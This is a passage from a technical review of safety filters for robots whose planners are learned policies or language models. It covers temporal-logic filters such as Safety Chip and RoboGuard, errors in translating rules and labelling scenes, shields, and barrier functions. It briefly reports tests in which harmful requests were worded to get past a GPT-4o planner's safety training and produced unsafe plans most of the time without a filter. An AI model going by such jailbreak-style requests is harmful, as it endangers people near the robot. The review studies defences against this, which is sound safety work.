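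*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error. For 300 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.07, so a measured success rate of 0.99 would certify only 0.92. Five such workers in sequence would have a bound of 0.66 instead of 0.95. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound, and 300 successes in 300 runs would certify 0.99. But either calculation covers the worst entry state only if the designer tests every entry state separately, which is impossible for the rolling ball because it has infinitely many. The designer can also shrink the entry set. In the grid example, removing (0,0) raises the worst case from 0 to 0.9, and removing (0,1) as well raises it to 1.

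An average over entry states is accurate if the robot arrives in each state as often as the average assumes. Delgrange and colleagues rely on this in their planner, but they estimate the arrival frequencies by running the workers in random order. A planner that heads for a goal may bring the robot into a room when the adversaries are in different positions than in the random runs, which could explain part of the gap between predicted and observed success. They prove a bound that allows for such a shift if training covers exactly the entry states that occur in use. The bound multiplies the loss by a factor that includes the largest ratio between the two sets of frequencies, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, that power is about 14,000.

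Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train each worker together with a certificate, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, and combine the certificates into a guarantee for the whole task. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. If it is never negative and starts at 1 or less, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if such a function is at most 1 on all entry states and at least 20 on all unsafe states, the risk of reaching an unsafe state is at most 5 per cent from any entry state. The function must also decrease on average until the worker reaches its exit, or the worker could stay safe without ever getting there. The designer needs the transition probabilities, or reliable bounds on them, to verify these conditions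 everywhere. Delgrange and colleagues point out that the method covers static obstacles, whereas the adversaries in their own tests move from room to room.

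## Temporal-logic filters on language-model planners

So far, the designer has stated the workers' requirements as sets of states. In many robots, the manager is now a language model (a neural network trained on text, such as OpenAI's GPT-4), and the workers are ready-made skills with names like goto and grab. A person types an instruction, and the language model outputs a list of skills to run. The safety rules are also sentences, such as "never enter the laboratory", and a filter can enforce them only after they are translated into a form an algorithm can check.

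### From a sentence to an automaton

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early filter of this kind. A language model translates each rule into linear temporal logic, an expert corrects the formulas, and software combines them into one automaton of the kind used in shield synthesis. The automaton checks each skill before the robot runs it. If the skill would break a rule, the filter blocks it and sends the manager a written explanation, and the manager proposes something else.

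Take the rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The translator finds the phrases that refer to objects, replaces them with letters, and translates the simpler sentence "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" as

¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C).

The robot must not hold A until B is in C. The translator then replaces each letter with the most similar name in the robot's list of objects.

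The Safety Chip allows a skill if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards. Unlike a synthesized shield, it doesn't solve a game on a model of the environment, so it doesn't check whether the robot can actually complete the task. Suppose the robot may pass through the hallway only once and must visit the television afterwards. If the television is on the side where the robot started, the filter allows the first crossing, and the robot then can't reach the television without breaking the hallway rule.

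Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 household tasks in a simulated home, with one to five rules per task and GPT-4 as the manager. One set of rules covered only visits to four rooms, and the other also covered objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The first two rows of the table are for runs without a filter.

| Manager | Room rules: tasks completed | Room rules: runs without a violation | Object rules: tasks completed | Object rules: runs without a violation |
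|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in its instructions | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The perfect safety scores are less impressive than they look, because the filter enforced the same formulas that defined a violation and got every object's state directly from the simulator. The filter enforced its formulas just as strictly in the third row, so the violations there must have come mainly from mistranslated rules, which also made some tasks impossible to complete.

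On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task, the checked version again broke no rules and completed 98 per cent of its tasks. A manager that had the rules only in its instructions completed as many tasks but broke at least one rule in about two thirds of runs, including every run with more than five rules.

### Checking the names of skills

An expert can't check formulas for a scene the robot has just discovered. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a filter that writes its formulas while the robot works. A second language model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, a list of the robot's skills, and a map of regions and objects. It never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't mislead it directly. If the map shows a person in the region ground_21, the model might write G(¬goto(ground_21)),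 which forbids the robot from going there.

RoboGuard then runs the names of the skills in the manager's plan through an automaton. If the plan passes, it goes to the robot unchanged. If it fails, the filter withholds the whole plan and returns the safety formula instead.

The main tests gave a GPT-4o planner 70 harmful requests in three simulated environments. When the requests were worded to get past the planner's own safety training, it produced an unsafe plan 92.3 per cent of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. The planner also completed all of its harmless tasks with RoboGuard on.

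Those harmless tasks were simple, such as inspecting a plant or finding a place to sit. They provide little evidence of how much a robot would be restricted by closing every region that contains a person, which could be a lot in a busy office. RoboGuard needs such broad bans because the action is written goto(ground_21) whether the robot will stop at a distance from someone or run into them.

### The cup and the forbidden room

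A check on names can miss a violation that happens on the way to a permitted destination. In an invented example, a robot in the kitchen receives the instruction "carry the cup to the table". The table is in the dining room, and the shortest route there goes through a laboratory, while a longer one uses the corridor. The rule "never enter the laboratory" is translated as G(¬goto(laboratory)).

| Skill in the plan | Predicted result | Rooms the robot occupies |
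|---|---|---|
| grab(cup) | The robot holds the cup | Kitchen |
| goto(dining_room) | The robot is in the dining room | Kitchen, laboratory, dining room |
| put(cup, table) | The cup is on the table | Dining room |

The plan passes because goto(laboratory) isn't in the first column. If the rule were rewritten as G(¬at(laboratory)), the filter would still pass the plan if it had only the predicted results in the second column. It would need the third column to reject the plan. RoboGuard's goto skill takes the most efficient path through the map, which here would take the robot through the laboratory.

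Action names can also be misleading in rules about staying somewhere. To keep the robot from blocking a doorway, RoboGuard uses G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)), which is meant to make it leave. But a plan that goes to the doorway and then answers the user's question from there satisfies the formula. The second step isn't a goto, so ¬goto(doorway_1) is true even though the robot hasn't moved.

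The Safety Chip handles the cup correctly if its predictions are right, because it tracks whether each proposition is true "at and between each action". In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot passes a lamp and goes through a hallway in a single walk from a bookshelf to a bedside table, and the filter records both. One rule required the robot to visit a statue after any time in the hallway, so the filter later blocked it from stopping until it had done so, even though the manager had never ordered a visit to the hallway. This tracking assumes a perfect model of where each skill takes the robot.

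RoboGuard could easily do something similar, because its filter and its goto skill use the same map. The skill could report its path before the robot moves, and the filter could check every region on it. Alternatively, goto could accept only neighbouring regions, so the manager would have to name the laboratory in any plan that passes through it.

*LTLCodeGen* (2025) builds the rule into its path search. It combines map positions, their labels and the automaton's states into one graph, and checks each one-step movement. A controller then follows the path, so any remaining risk depends on how far the robot strays from it.

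A designer could also give goto a list of places to avoid. One baseline that Yang and colleagues ran on a real robot had such a list, which the language model filled in when it wrote the robot's program. Only 55 per cent of that baseline's runs were free of violations, so it would be safer for the filter to fill in the list.

### Errors in translating rules

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever the manager proposes. But if a formula is wrong, the automaton still enforces it.

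Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested RoboGuard independently in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. It let through 4 harmful plans out of 70 on RoboGuard's own kind of request, and 9 out of 97 on longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless steps with a harmful one. They traced every harmful plan that passed to an incorrect formula. One instruction asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote G(¬switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off, so the filter would have rejected a plan that removed the danger.

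RoboGuard handled only 16 per cent of the longer instructions correctly, because it can't remove one bad step and keep the rest. Taheri and colleagues' own system, RuleGraph, splits an instruction into parts and drops the harmful ones. A language model then judges the new plan against rules in plain English, which avoids errors in writing formulas. RuleGraph handled 84 per cent of the same instructions correctly and let no harmful plan through, although 0 out of 97 is compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. RuleGraph might also miss the cup, because its simulation of the walk skill records only the destination.

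*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language-model judge missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83 per cent of unsafe robot runs. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when a robot's manager received feedback from a temporal-logic checker, compared with 5.2 points when the feedback came from the judge.

Zhan and colleagues also measured how often language models translate household safety rules correctly. They converted each model's formula and a reference formula into automata and checked whether the two accepted exactly the same traces. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 84.5 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 82.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent. If errors are independent, Claude Sonnet 4 would translate all five rules for a five-rule robot correctly about 37 per cent of the time.

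Almost none of these formulas had grammatical errors, so a syntax check would not have caught the mistakes. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports the same gap between correct syntax and correct meaning for a small model, Mistral-7B. With help from examples and a grammar checker, about 93 per cent of its formulas were well formed, but only about 40 per cent had the right meaning.

Some mistakes recur when natural language is translated into temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found if-then rules written in the wrong direction and two-sided rules with one side missing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a model that treated "unless" as a simple "not" and lost the condition that ends the rule. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o got at most 14.7 per cent of a difficult set of software requirements right, mainly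 because it used names that didn't match the ones it had been given. Names can also change in a robot's instructions. In the Safety Chip's pie example, "fridge" becomes "freezer" in the final formula, which would be wrong in a kitchen that has both.

People make these mistakes as well. The Safety Chip's translator learns from a list of sample translations, and two of the samples express the same rule in different words:

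| Sample sentence | Sample formula |
|---|---|
| "pick up A before going to B" | ¬agent_at(B) W is_grabbed(A) |
| "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" | ¬is_grabbed(A) W agent_at(B) |

W means "until", except that the second event may never happen. The first formula is correct, but the second is backwards because it stops the robot from picking up A until it has been to B.

A designer can catch many such errors by running a few short traces with known answers through the automaton before using it. A trace in which the robot goes to B without visiting A should fail, but the backwards formula accepts it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides such traces with its test sentences. This check is harder to apply to RoboGuard, which writes new formulas whenever the map changes.

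### Errors in labelling the scene

Even a correct formula needs correct labels. The proposition at(laboratory) is useful only if the robot's map labels the right room as the laboratory. Yang and colleagues assume that every label is correct, and Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation.

RoboGuard uses the map's labels both to decide which rules to write and to name the places in them. In one of its tests on a real robot, the map contained no people at first, so there was no rule against driving at one. The filter added the rule after the robot detected a person, and would not have added it if the robot had missed that person. RoboGuard's language model is also instructed not to infer much from generic region names. If the laboratory is labeled ground_7 and the map shows nothing dangerous inside, the filter has no basis for closing it.

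Mistakes in labels add to mistakes in translation. If a robot labels a hazard correctly 95 per cent of the time and its language model translates the matching rule correctly 82 per cent of the time, the label and the translation are both right only about 78 per cent of the time.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies temporal logic to language models that operate software tools. Much of what these models observe is text, which another language model reads to assign the labels. In the stricter version, the filter masks unsafe tool calls while the manager is writing them, so the manager can't ignore the filter. However, because the mask depends on the labels, a wrong label can leave an unsafe call available.

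### From the plan to the movement

A filter that predicts results needs to know what its skills do, which is difficult if they are learned. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* takes a probabilistic approach. This 2026 paper describes a robot whose policy proposes several short sequences of actions. A learned model predicts which propositions each sequence A will change, and therefore which automaton state q′ is likely to follow. The score is

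U(A) = Σ_q′ P(q′ | A) v(q′),

where v(q′) is higher for states closer to satisfying the formula, and P also depends on the current situation. The robot runs the sequence with the highest score. If the model predicts only the changes at the end of a sequence, it can still miss a room that the robot passes through.

Other hazards, such as a robot arm putting a phone down too close to water, don't appear in a plan. Zhan and colleagues checked high-level plans in one simulator and complete movements in another.

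| Manager | Plans without a violation | Executions without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% |

The two columns cover different tasks and rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure how often a safe plan leads to an unsafe movement. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the safest plans and the second-worst executions. Zhan and colleagues blame badly chosen details, such as coordinates, and low-level controllers that have no safety checks of their own.

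*SafeManip* (2026) applies temporal logic to the movement itself, checking it 20 times per second of simulated time. But it works on recordings of finished runs, so it can detect violations but not prevent them.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, a system that intervenes while the robot is moving. A model that interprets camera images infers the rules for the current scene and marks where the robot may go. A control barrier function then limits the robot's movements to keep it inside the permitted area. If the laboratory were marked as forbidden, CORE could stop the robot at the door even after a filter on skill names had approved the trip. CORE still has to recognise the laboratory, so its safety guarantee is probabilistic and allows for errors in perception.

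## When is checking commands enough?

CORE checks the robot's movements as well as its commands, so it can stop the robot at a forbidden door after a filter has approved the trip. A designer can leave out this second check if the filter on commands is good enough. A robot that starts in a safe state never enters the unsafe set if four conditions hold:

1. Coverage: the check covers every state the robot may pass through until the command ends, including the last one.
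2. Behaviour: the worker and the environment stay within what the check assumed about them.
3. Freshness: the information behind the check, such as the positions of obstacles, remains valid while the command runs.
4. Fallback: at every decision point, the manager has either a command that passes the check or a fallback that meets the other three conditions.

### Proof by induction over commands

Let C(s, o) be the set of states that the check treats as possible when the manager issues command o in state s. The filter approves o only if C(s, o) shares no state with the unsafe set U. The claim is that the robot reaches every decision point without having entered U.

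The claim holds at the first decision point because the robot starts in a safe state. Suppose it holds at decision point n. The fallback condition ensures that the robot has an approved command or a fallback to carry out. The coverage condition ensures that C(s, o) contains every state possible under the check's assumptions up to the next decision point. The behaviour and freshness conditions ensure that these assumptions are true, so the robot stays inside C(s, o), which contains no unsafe state. It therefore reaches decision point n + 1 safely. If a command never ends, C(s, o) has to contain all later states, so the proof needs no further steps.

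On the grid, all four conditions hold when the manager sends the distance-driven worker to (0,2), then (4,2), then (4,0). The worker is fixed, the hazard doesn't move, every command passes the check, and the three sets contain only cells from column 0, row 2 and column 4.

The proof doesn't depend on how the manager chooses among approved commands, so the manager can be an untrained neural network. But it doesn't show that the robot will ever reach its goal, since a robot that never leaves the start also meets the safety guarantee. If the filter allows a risk of up to ε per command, the total risk after n commands is at most nε, by the same induction.

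### States that the check leaves out

A check on destinations fails the coverage condition because its C(s, o) contains only the destination, not the states along the way. The satellite shield's model also omits the states between decision points. In the ITES maze experiment, when only the manager was constrained, the robot could still break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

The reply is to check the whole route, but a computer can check only finitely many moments. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large a safety margin closes the gaps. If the checks are T seconds apart, the state changes at a rate of at most v, and the safety score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, the margin is

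½ × T × v × L.

The factor of ½ appears because every moment is within half an interval of a check. For the spacecraft battery, the formula again gives a margin of 5.5 points.

A limit on acceleration allows a smaller margin. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) draws a straight line between the robot's positions at two successive checks. If the checks are T seconds apart and acceleration is at most a, the true path strays from this line by at most aT²/8. With a limit of 10 metres per second squared, that is 5 centimetres for checks 0.2 seconds apart and 0.02 millimetres for checks 4 milliseconds apart.

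### Workers that change

Even a check on the whole route can mispredict what the worker will do. If the filter assumes the worker will follow the best available route, but the worker is rewarded for getting close to the subgoal, the worker takes a shortcut that the filter didn't check. A worker that is still learning may also change its behavior after the designer has measured it.

*S3* (2026) describes how a manager and a worker that train together make each other's task unstable. Its method teaches the manager to prefer subgoals with predictable outcomes. For example, if the manager can't reliably predict whether the worker can get through a narrow doorway, it picks a nearby hallway junction instead. This makes the forecasts more reliable, but a predictable worker may still be unsafe, like the distance-driven worker on the grid.

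The simplest remedy is to freeze the worker, as CoSHRL does. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, go further and use a fixed formula as the worker, which turns a subgoal into a safe action. They prove that the probabilities of a command's outcomes then stay the same while the manager trains. The proof treats the commands of all agents together, so the outcomes of one manager's command can still change as the other managers learn. Freezing also preserves the worker's faults, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is less suitable for tasks such as handling objects.

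If the worker has to keep learning, the designer can re-estimate its safety after each update. Rabiee and Safari do this with a model of the system. They start from small regions where a hand-designed controller can keep the system safe forever, and train a neural network to steer the system back to one of them from farther away. A state counts as safe for the current network only if a simulation of that network stays safe and ends in one of the regions. A badly trained network therefore reduces the area the system may explore but doesn't cause accidents. In their example, an inverted pendulum, there were no safety violations during training.

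Without a model, re-estimation after every update requires the designer to repeat hundreds of test runs for each command and starting state.

The third remedy is to allow for anything the worker might do. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, lets an untrusted controller act only in the set

R(φ, 2Δ) = {s in φ : Reach(s, *, 2Δ) ⊆ φ}.

Here φ is the set of safe states, Δ is the longest time between checks, and Reach(s, *, 2Δ) contains every state the robot could reach within 2Δ under any control. If the robot passes a check, the next check comes within Δ, which leaves at least another Δ for a trusted controller to take over.

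This works only over short periods. If the check on the grid runs after every move, the untrusted worker may act only in the 6 of 15 cells that are at least three moves from the hazard. The start and (4,0) are both two moves away, so a trusted controller would have to begin and finish the trip. With a check after every second move, no cell would be far enough away. This kind of bound therefore doesn't help with a command that lasts 8 moves, unless something else limits the worker, as in FaSTrack.

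### Information that goes out of date

A door may close or a person may step into the robot's path while a command is running. The longer the command runs, the more likely such changes are. The usual remedy is interruption, in which the manager reconsiders a command before it ends.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a manager that reconsiders its command at regular intervals, which can range from one step to the whole length of the command. Sutton and colleagues proved that for fixed options, interrupting one to start another of higher value never lowers the expected reward. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) proves the same for the average reward per step. Neither result concerns safety, and if the reward doesn't account for the hazard, the higher-value option may be the more dangerous one. While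 the agent is still learning its options, unrestricted interruption can also defeat the purpose of the hierarchy, because the agent may learn to end every option after one step.

*Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) tested interrupting subgoals in simulated drawbridge and platform tasks with sudden changes. An earlier hierarchy that couldn't change a subgoal once the manager had issued it performed poorly. Agents that could interrupt subgoals learned to drop an invalid one soon after the first sign of a problem, and performed considerably better. These results measure task performance, but a safety filter would also need a check on whether each interruption left the robot in a safe state.

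Letting the manager interrupt may not keep the robot safe. If the robot is moving at speed 3 on the straight track and a gate closes 3 columns ahead, it can't brake in time, however promptly the manager interrupts. The check has to cover what happens if the manager interrupts at any moment, as well as what happens if it doesn't.

Starting a new behaviour can be dangerous too. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023), a thesis, requires a robot to be inside the new behaviour's region of attraction when it switches. It also investigates how the robot can learn to move towards that region if it isn't already heading there. *Safe Adaptive Switching among Dynamical Movement Primitives* (2018) proves that walking robots stay safe under small enough disturbances if they don't switch too often. A manager that interrupts at every false alarm could switch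 too often for this guarantee to hold.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff) combines long commands with frequent checks. A learned policy sets a new target for a robot arm's joints every 200 milliseconds, while a shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times per command. Each check covers one short step towards the target followed by a complete stop. If the arm could touch a person before it stops, the shield carries out the last stop it verified. As in BRSL, the safety proof proceeds by induction from one verified stop to the next.

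The shield assumes that no part of a person moves faster than 2 metres per second and allows for every motion within that limit. At the arm's physical limits, stopping from top speed takes about 0.23 seconds, during which a person can move 46 centimetres. If the shield approved each 200-millisecond command as a whole, it would have to allow for about 85 centimetres of movement. Checking more often than once per command therefore lets the arm work much closer to people.

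In simulations with recorded human motion, an unshielded agent had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes with random goals, and the shielded agent had none. Both reached about 65 per cent of their goals. In a second task, where a person blocked the direct path, the unshielded agent never learned to reach the goal. The shielded agent learned to go around the person, probably because collisions no longer ended its episodes early.

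"Safe" here allows the person to walk into the arm after it has stopped, as the safety standard does. This happened in about 10 per cent of the episodes with random goals. The guarantee assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly and that sensors locate the person within a known error.

### When no command passes

A robot at (1,0) on the grid has a 10 per cent risk of slipping into the hazard whichever way it moves. A filter that allows no risk rejects every command that involves moving, so if the robot can't wait, it needs a fallback.

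A designer can guarantee a fallback by restricting where commands may end. Let B be a set of states in which a backup policy can keep the robot safe forever. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy can bring the robot from there into B without entering U. The filter approves a command only if its whole route is safe and every state where it might end is recoverable. If the robot starts in a recoverable state, an approved command takes it to another one. If no command passes, the backup policy takes the robot into B and keeps it there. The fallback condition then follows from the other three, if they also hold for the backup policy.

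*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies this rule to single actions. The shield predicts the next state under the learned policy and lets that policy act only if the state is recoverable. It requires no assumptions about the learned policy, which may be any neural network. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives braking as an example of a backup, which works only where there is enough room to stop. On the track, there isn't enough room to stop from column 3 at speed 2.

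A single backup policy can make the filter too cautious, so Rabiee and Safari use several and count a state as recoverable if at least one of them works from there. Their neural network is one of these backups, so it can enlarge the safe area without making the system less safe. When the robot's dynamics are uncertain, a designer may have to accept a high probability of recovery instead of certainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this with a learned model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and limits the risk at each step.

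Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. In one of Thumm and colleagues' tests, a robot must press the correct button among several, and a button can become the wrong one while the robot is touching it. The robot then breaks the rule even if it stays still, so they had to leave the buttons out of their shield.

Frequent switches between a learning policy and a backup recovery policy also hinder exploration, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022). The paper's method returns control to the learning policy only when it predicts no further switch for a set period.

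### Checking the worker's actions instead

A designer could instead check every action of the worker. The same proof applies if each action is treated as a command that lasts one step. The check doesn't have to predict what the worker will do, because it already has the proposed action, and its information has to stay valid for only one step. These are large advantages when the worker is a neural network and the surroundings change quickly. But the check still needs a correct model of how the robot responds, and every state must have a safe action.

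A check that looks only one step ahead can allow a state that is still safe but from which a violation is unavoidable, such as column 3 at speed 2 on the track. This may partly explain why the option shield of Ascari and colleagues had fewer violations than a one-step shield. A check can avoid this problem by testing whether a state is recoverable as well as safe, for instance by including the braking distance.

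Blocking actions can also stall the worker. Suppose a shield on the grid blocks every move into an exposed cell, and the manager issues (4,0) to a worker that trained without the shield. The worker keeps trying to move right, and the shield blocks each attempt until the worker's 8 moves run out. The robot stays safe but never leaves the start. If the manager issues (0,2), (4,2) and (4,0) instead, the same worker reaches (4,0) without the shield blocking any moves.

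The stall also causes trouble for the manager, which predicted that the robot would be at (4,0) and may have planned the next command from there. A check on commands that was correct for the original worker can be wrong for the worker and shield together, so a designer who adds a shield has to measure the commands' outcomes again with the shield in place.

### Barrier functions below a learned manager

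*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, Boston University and MIT) describes a two-level design for groups of vehicles. Each vehicle's manager chooses a skill, such as cruising at constant speed for a fixed distance. The worker carries out the skill until it is complete or time runs out, and checks every action with control barrier functions.

A control barrier function b(s) is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The worker may take only actions that satisfy

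db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety value b may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose b is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α(b) = b. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, and at 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away. At the wall it must stop.

At each step, the worker solves a small optimisation problem to choose its steering and acceleration. The barrier conditions are strict, while the conditions for progress on the skill can be relaxed, so safety takes priority when the two conflict. A neural network sets the problem's parameters, such as how strongly to penalise effort and how quickly b may fall. Ahmad and colleagues prove that if the barrier conditions hold at every step, every skill is safe, whatever the manager chooses.

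That "if" doesn't guarantee that the fallback condition holds. A car that is going too fast may have no steering or braking action that satisfies every barrier condition. Rabiee and Safari note more generally that limits on a system's controls can make it impossible to stay inside a set of safe states. Ahmad and colleagues reduce the danger by requiring a larger distance at higher speeds, but their proof doesn't show that a suitable action always exists.

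They tested the design in a traffic simulator with 15 to 40 cars. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The table shows average success rates. The last two columns are for versions with one level changed: a manager that picks skills at random, and a worker that ignores safety.

| Road layout | Best rival method | Full design | Random manager | Worker without barriers |
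|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Intersection | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Roundabout | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Bottleneck | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Tollgate | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |

In this traffic, the worker's checks mattered far more than the manager's choices. A random manager did fairly well with a safe worker, while a trained manager was nearly useless with an unsafe one. But the trained manager learned about safety only through penalties, and no filter checked its commands. So the results are strong evidence against relying on a well-trained manager, but weaker evidence against a filter that meets the four conditions. Such a filter would be hard to build here because it would have to predict the movements of dozens of other cars for as long as a skill runs.

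The full design still failed for 1 to 3 per cent of cars. Its barrier conditions use a simple model of a car, while the simulator uses a more detailed physics engine, so the behaviour condition holds only approximately. When Ahmad and colleagues narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 0.97 to 0.90. Some cars got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time, and others hit the edge of the road, which the barrier conditions are meant to prevent.

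Guo and colleagues criticise the design for solving an optimisation problem at every step. In their comparison, a worker of that type took more than five days to train for 200,000 steps, while one using their own formula took 8 to 10 hours. They also measured how often a safe worker gets stuck without a manager. In six navigation tasks, 97 to 99.6 per cent of agents stayed safe, but only 43 to 95 per cent also reached their goals. A learned manager raised the success rate from 43 to 94 per cent in one drone task but made almost no difference in another task. With the manager, fewer than 2 per cent of agents were involved in violations. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to time steps, limited sensing and the worker's practice of tracking only its nearest neighbours, none of which their proof covers.

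### Using both checks

Thumm and colleagues put a command filter on top of a step-by-step shield. The shield checks one step followed by a stop, as in the earlier work on the robot arm, and the safety proof depends only on this check. The filter checks the whole command followed by a stop. If the command fails this check, the filter either tries random replacements or looks for a nearby target that the robot can reach safely.

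In a simulated task with a robot arm and a person, the shield intervened on 2.5 per cent of the agent's commands when used alone. Adding the filter cut this to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance. In navigation tasks with more obstacles, randomly chosen replacement targets often failed the check too, and choosing a nearby target worked better.

They also tried penalising the agent for each intervention instead of filtering its commands. In the one task where they varied the penalty, a value of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. At 0.1, the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance collapsed.
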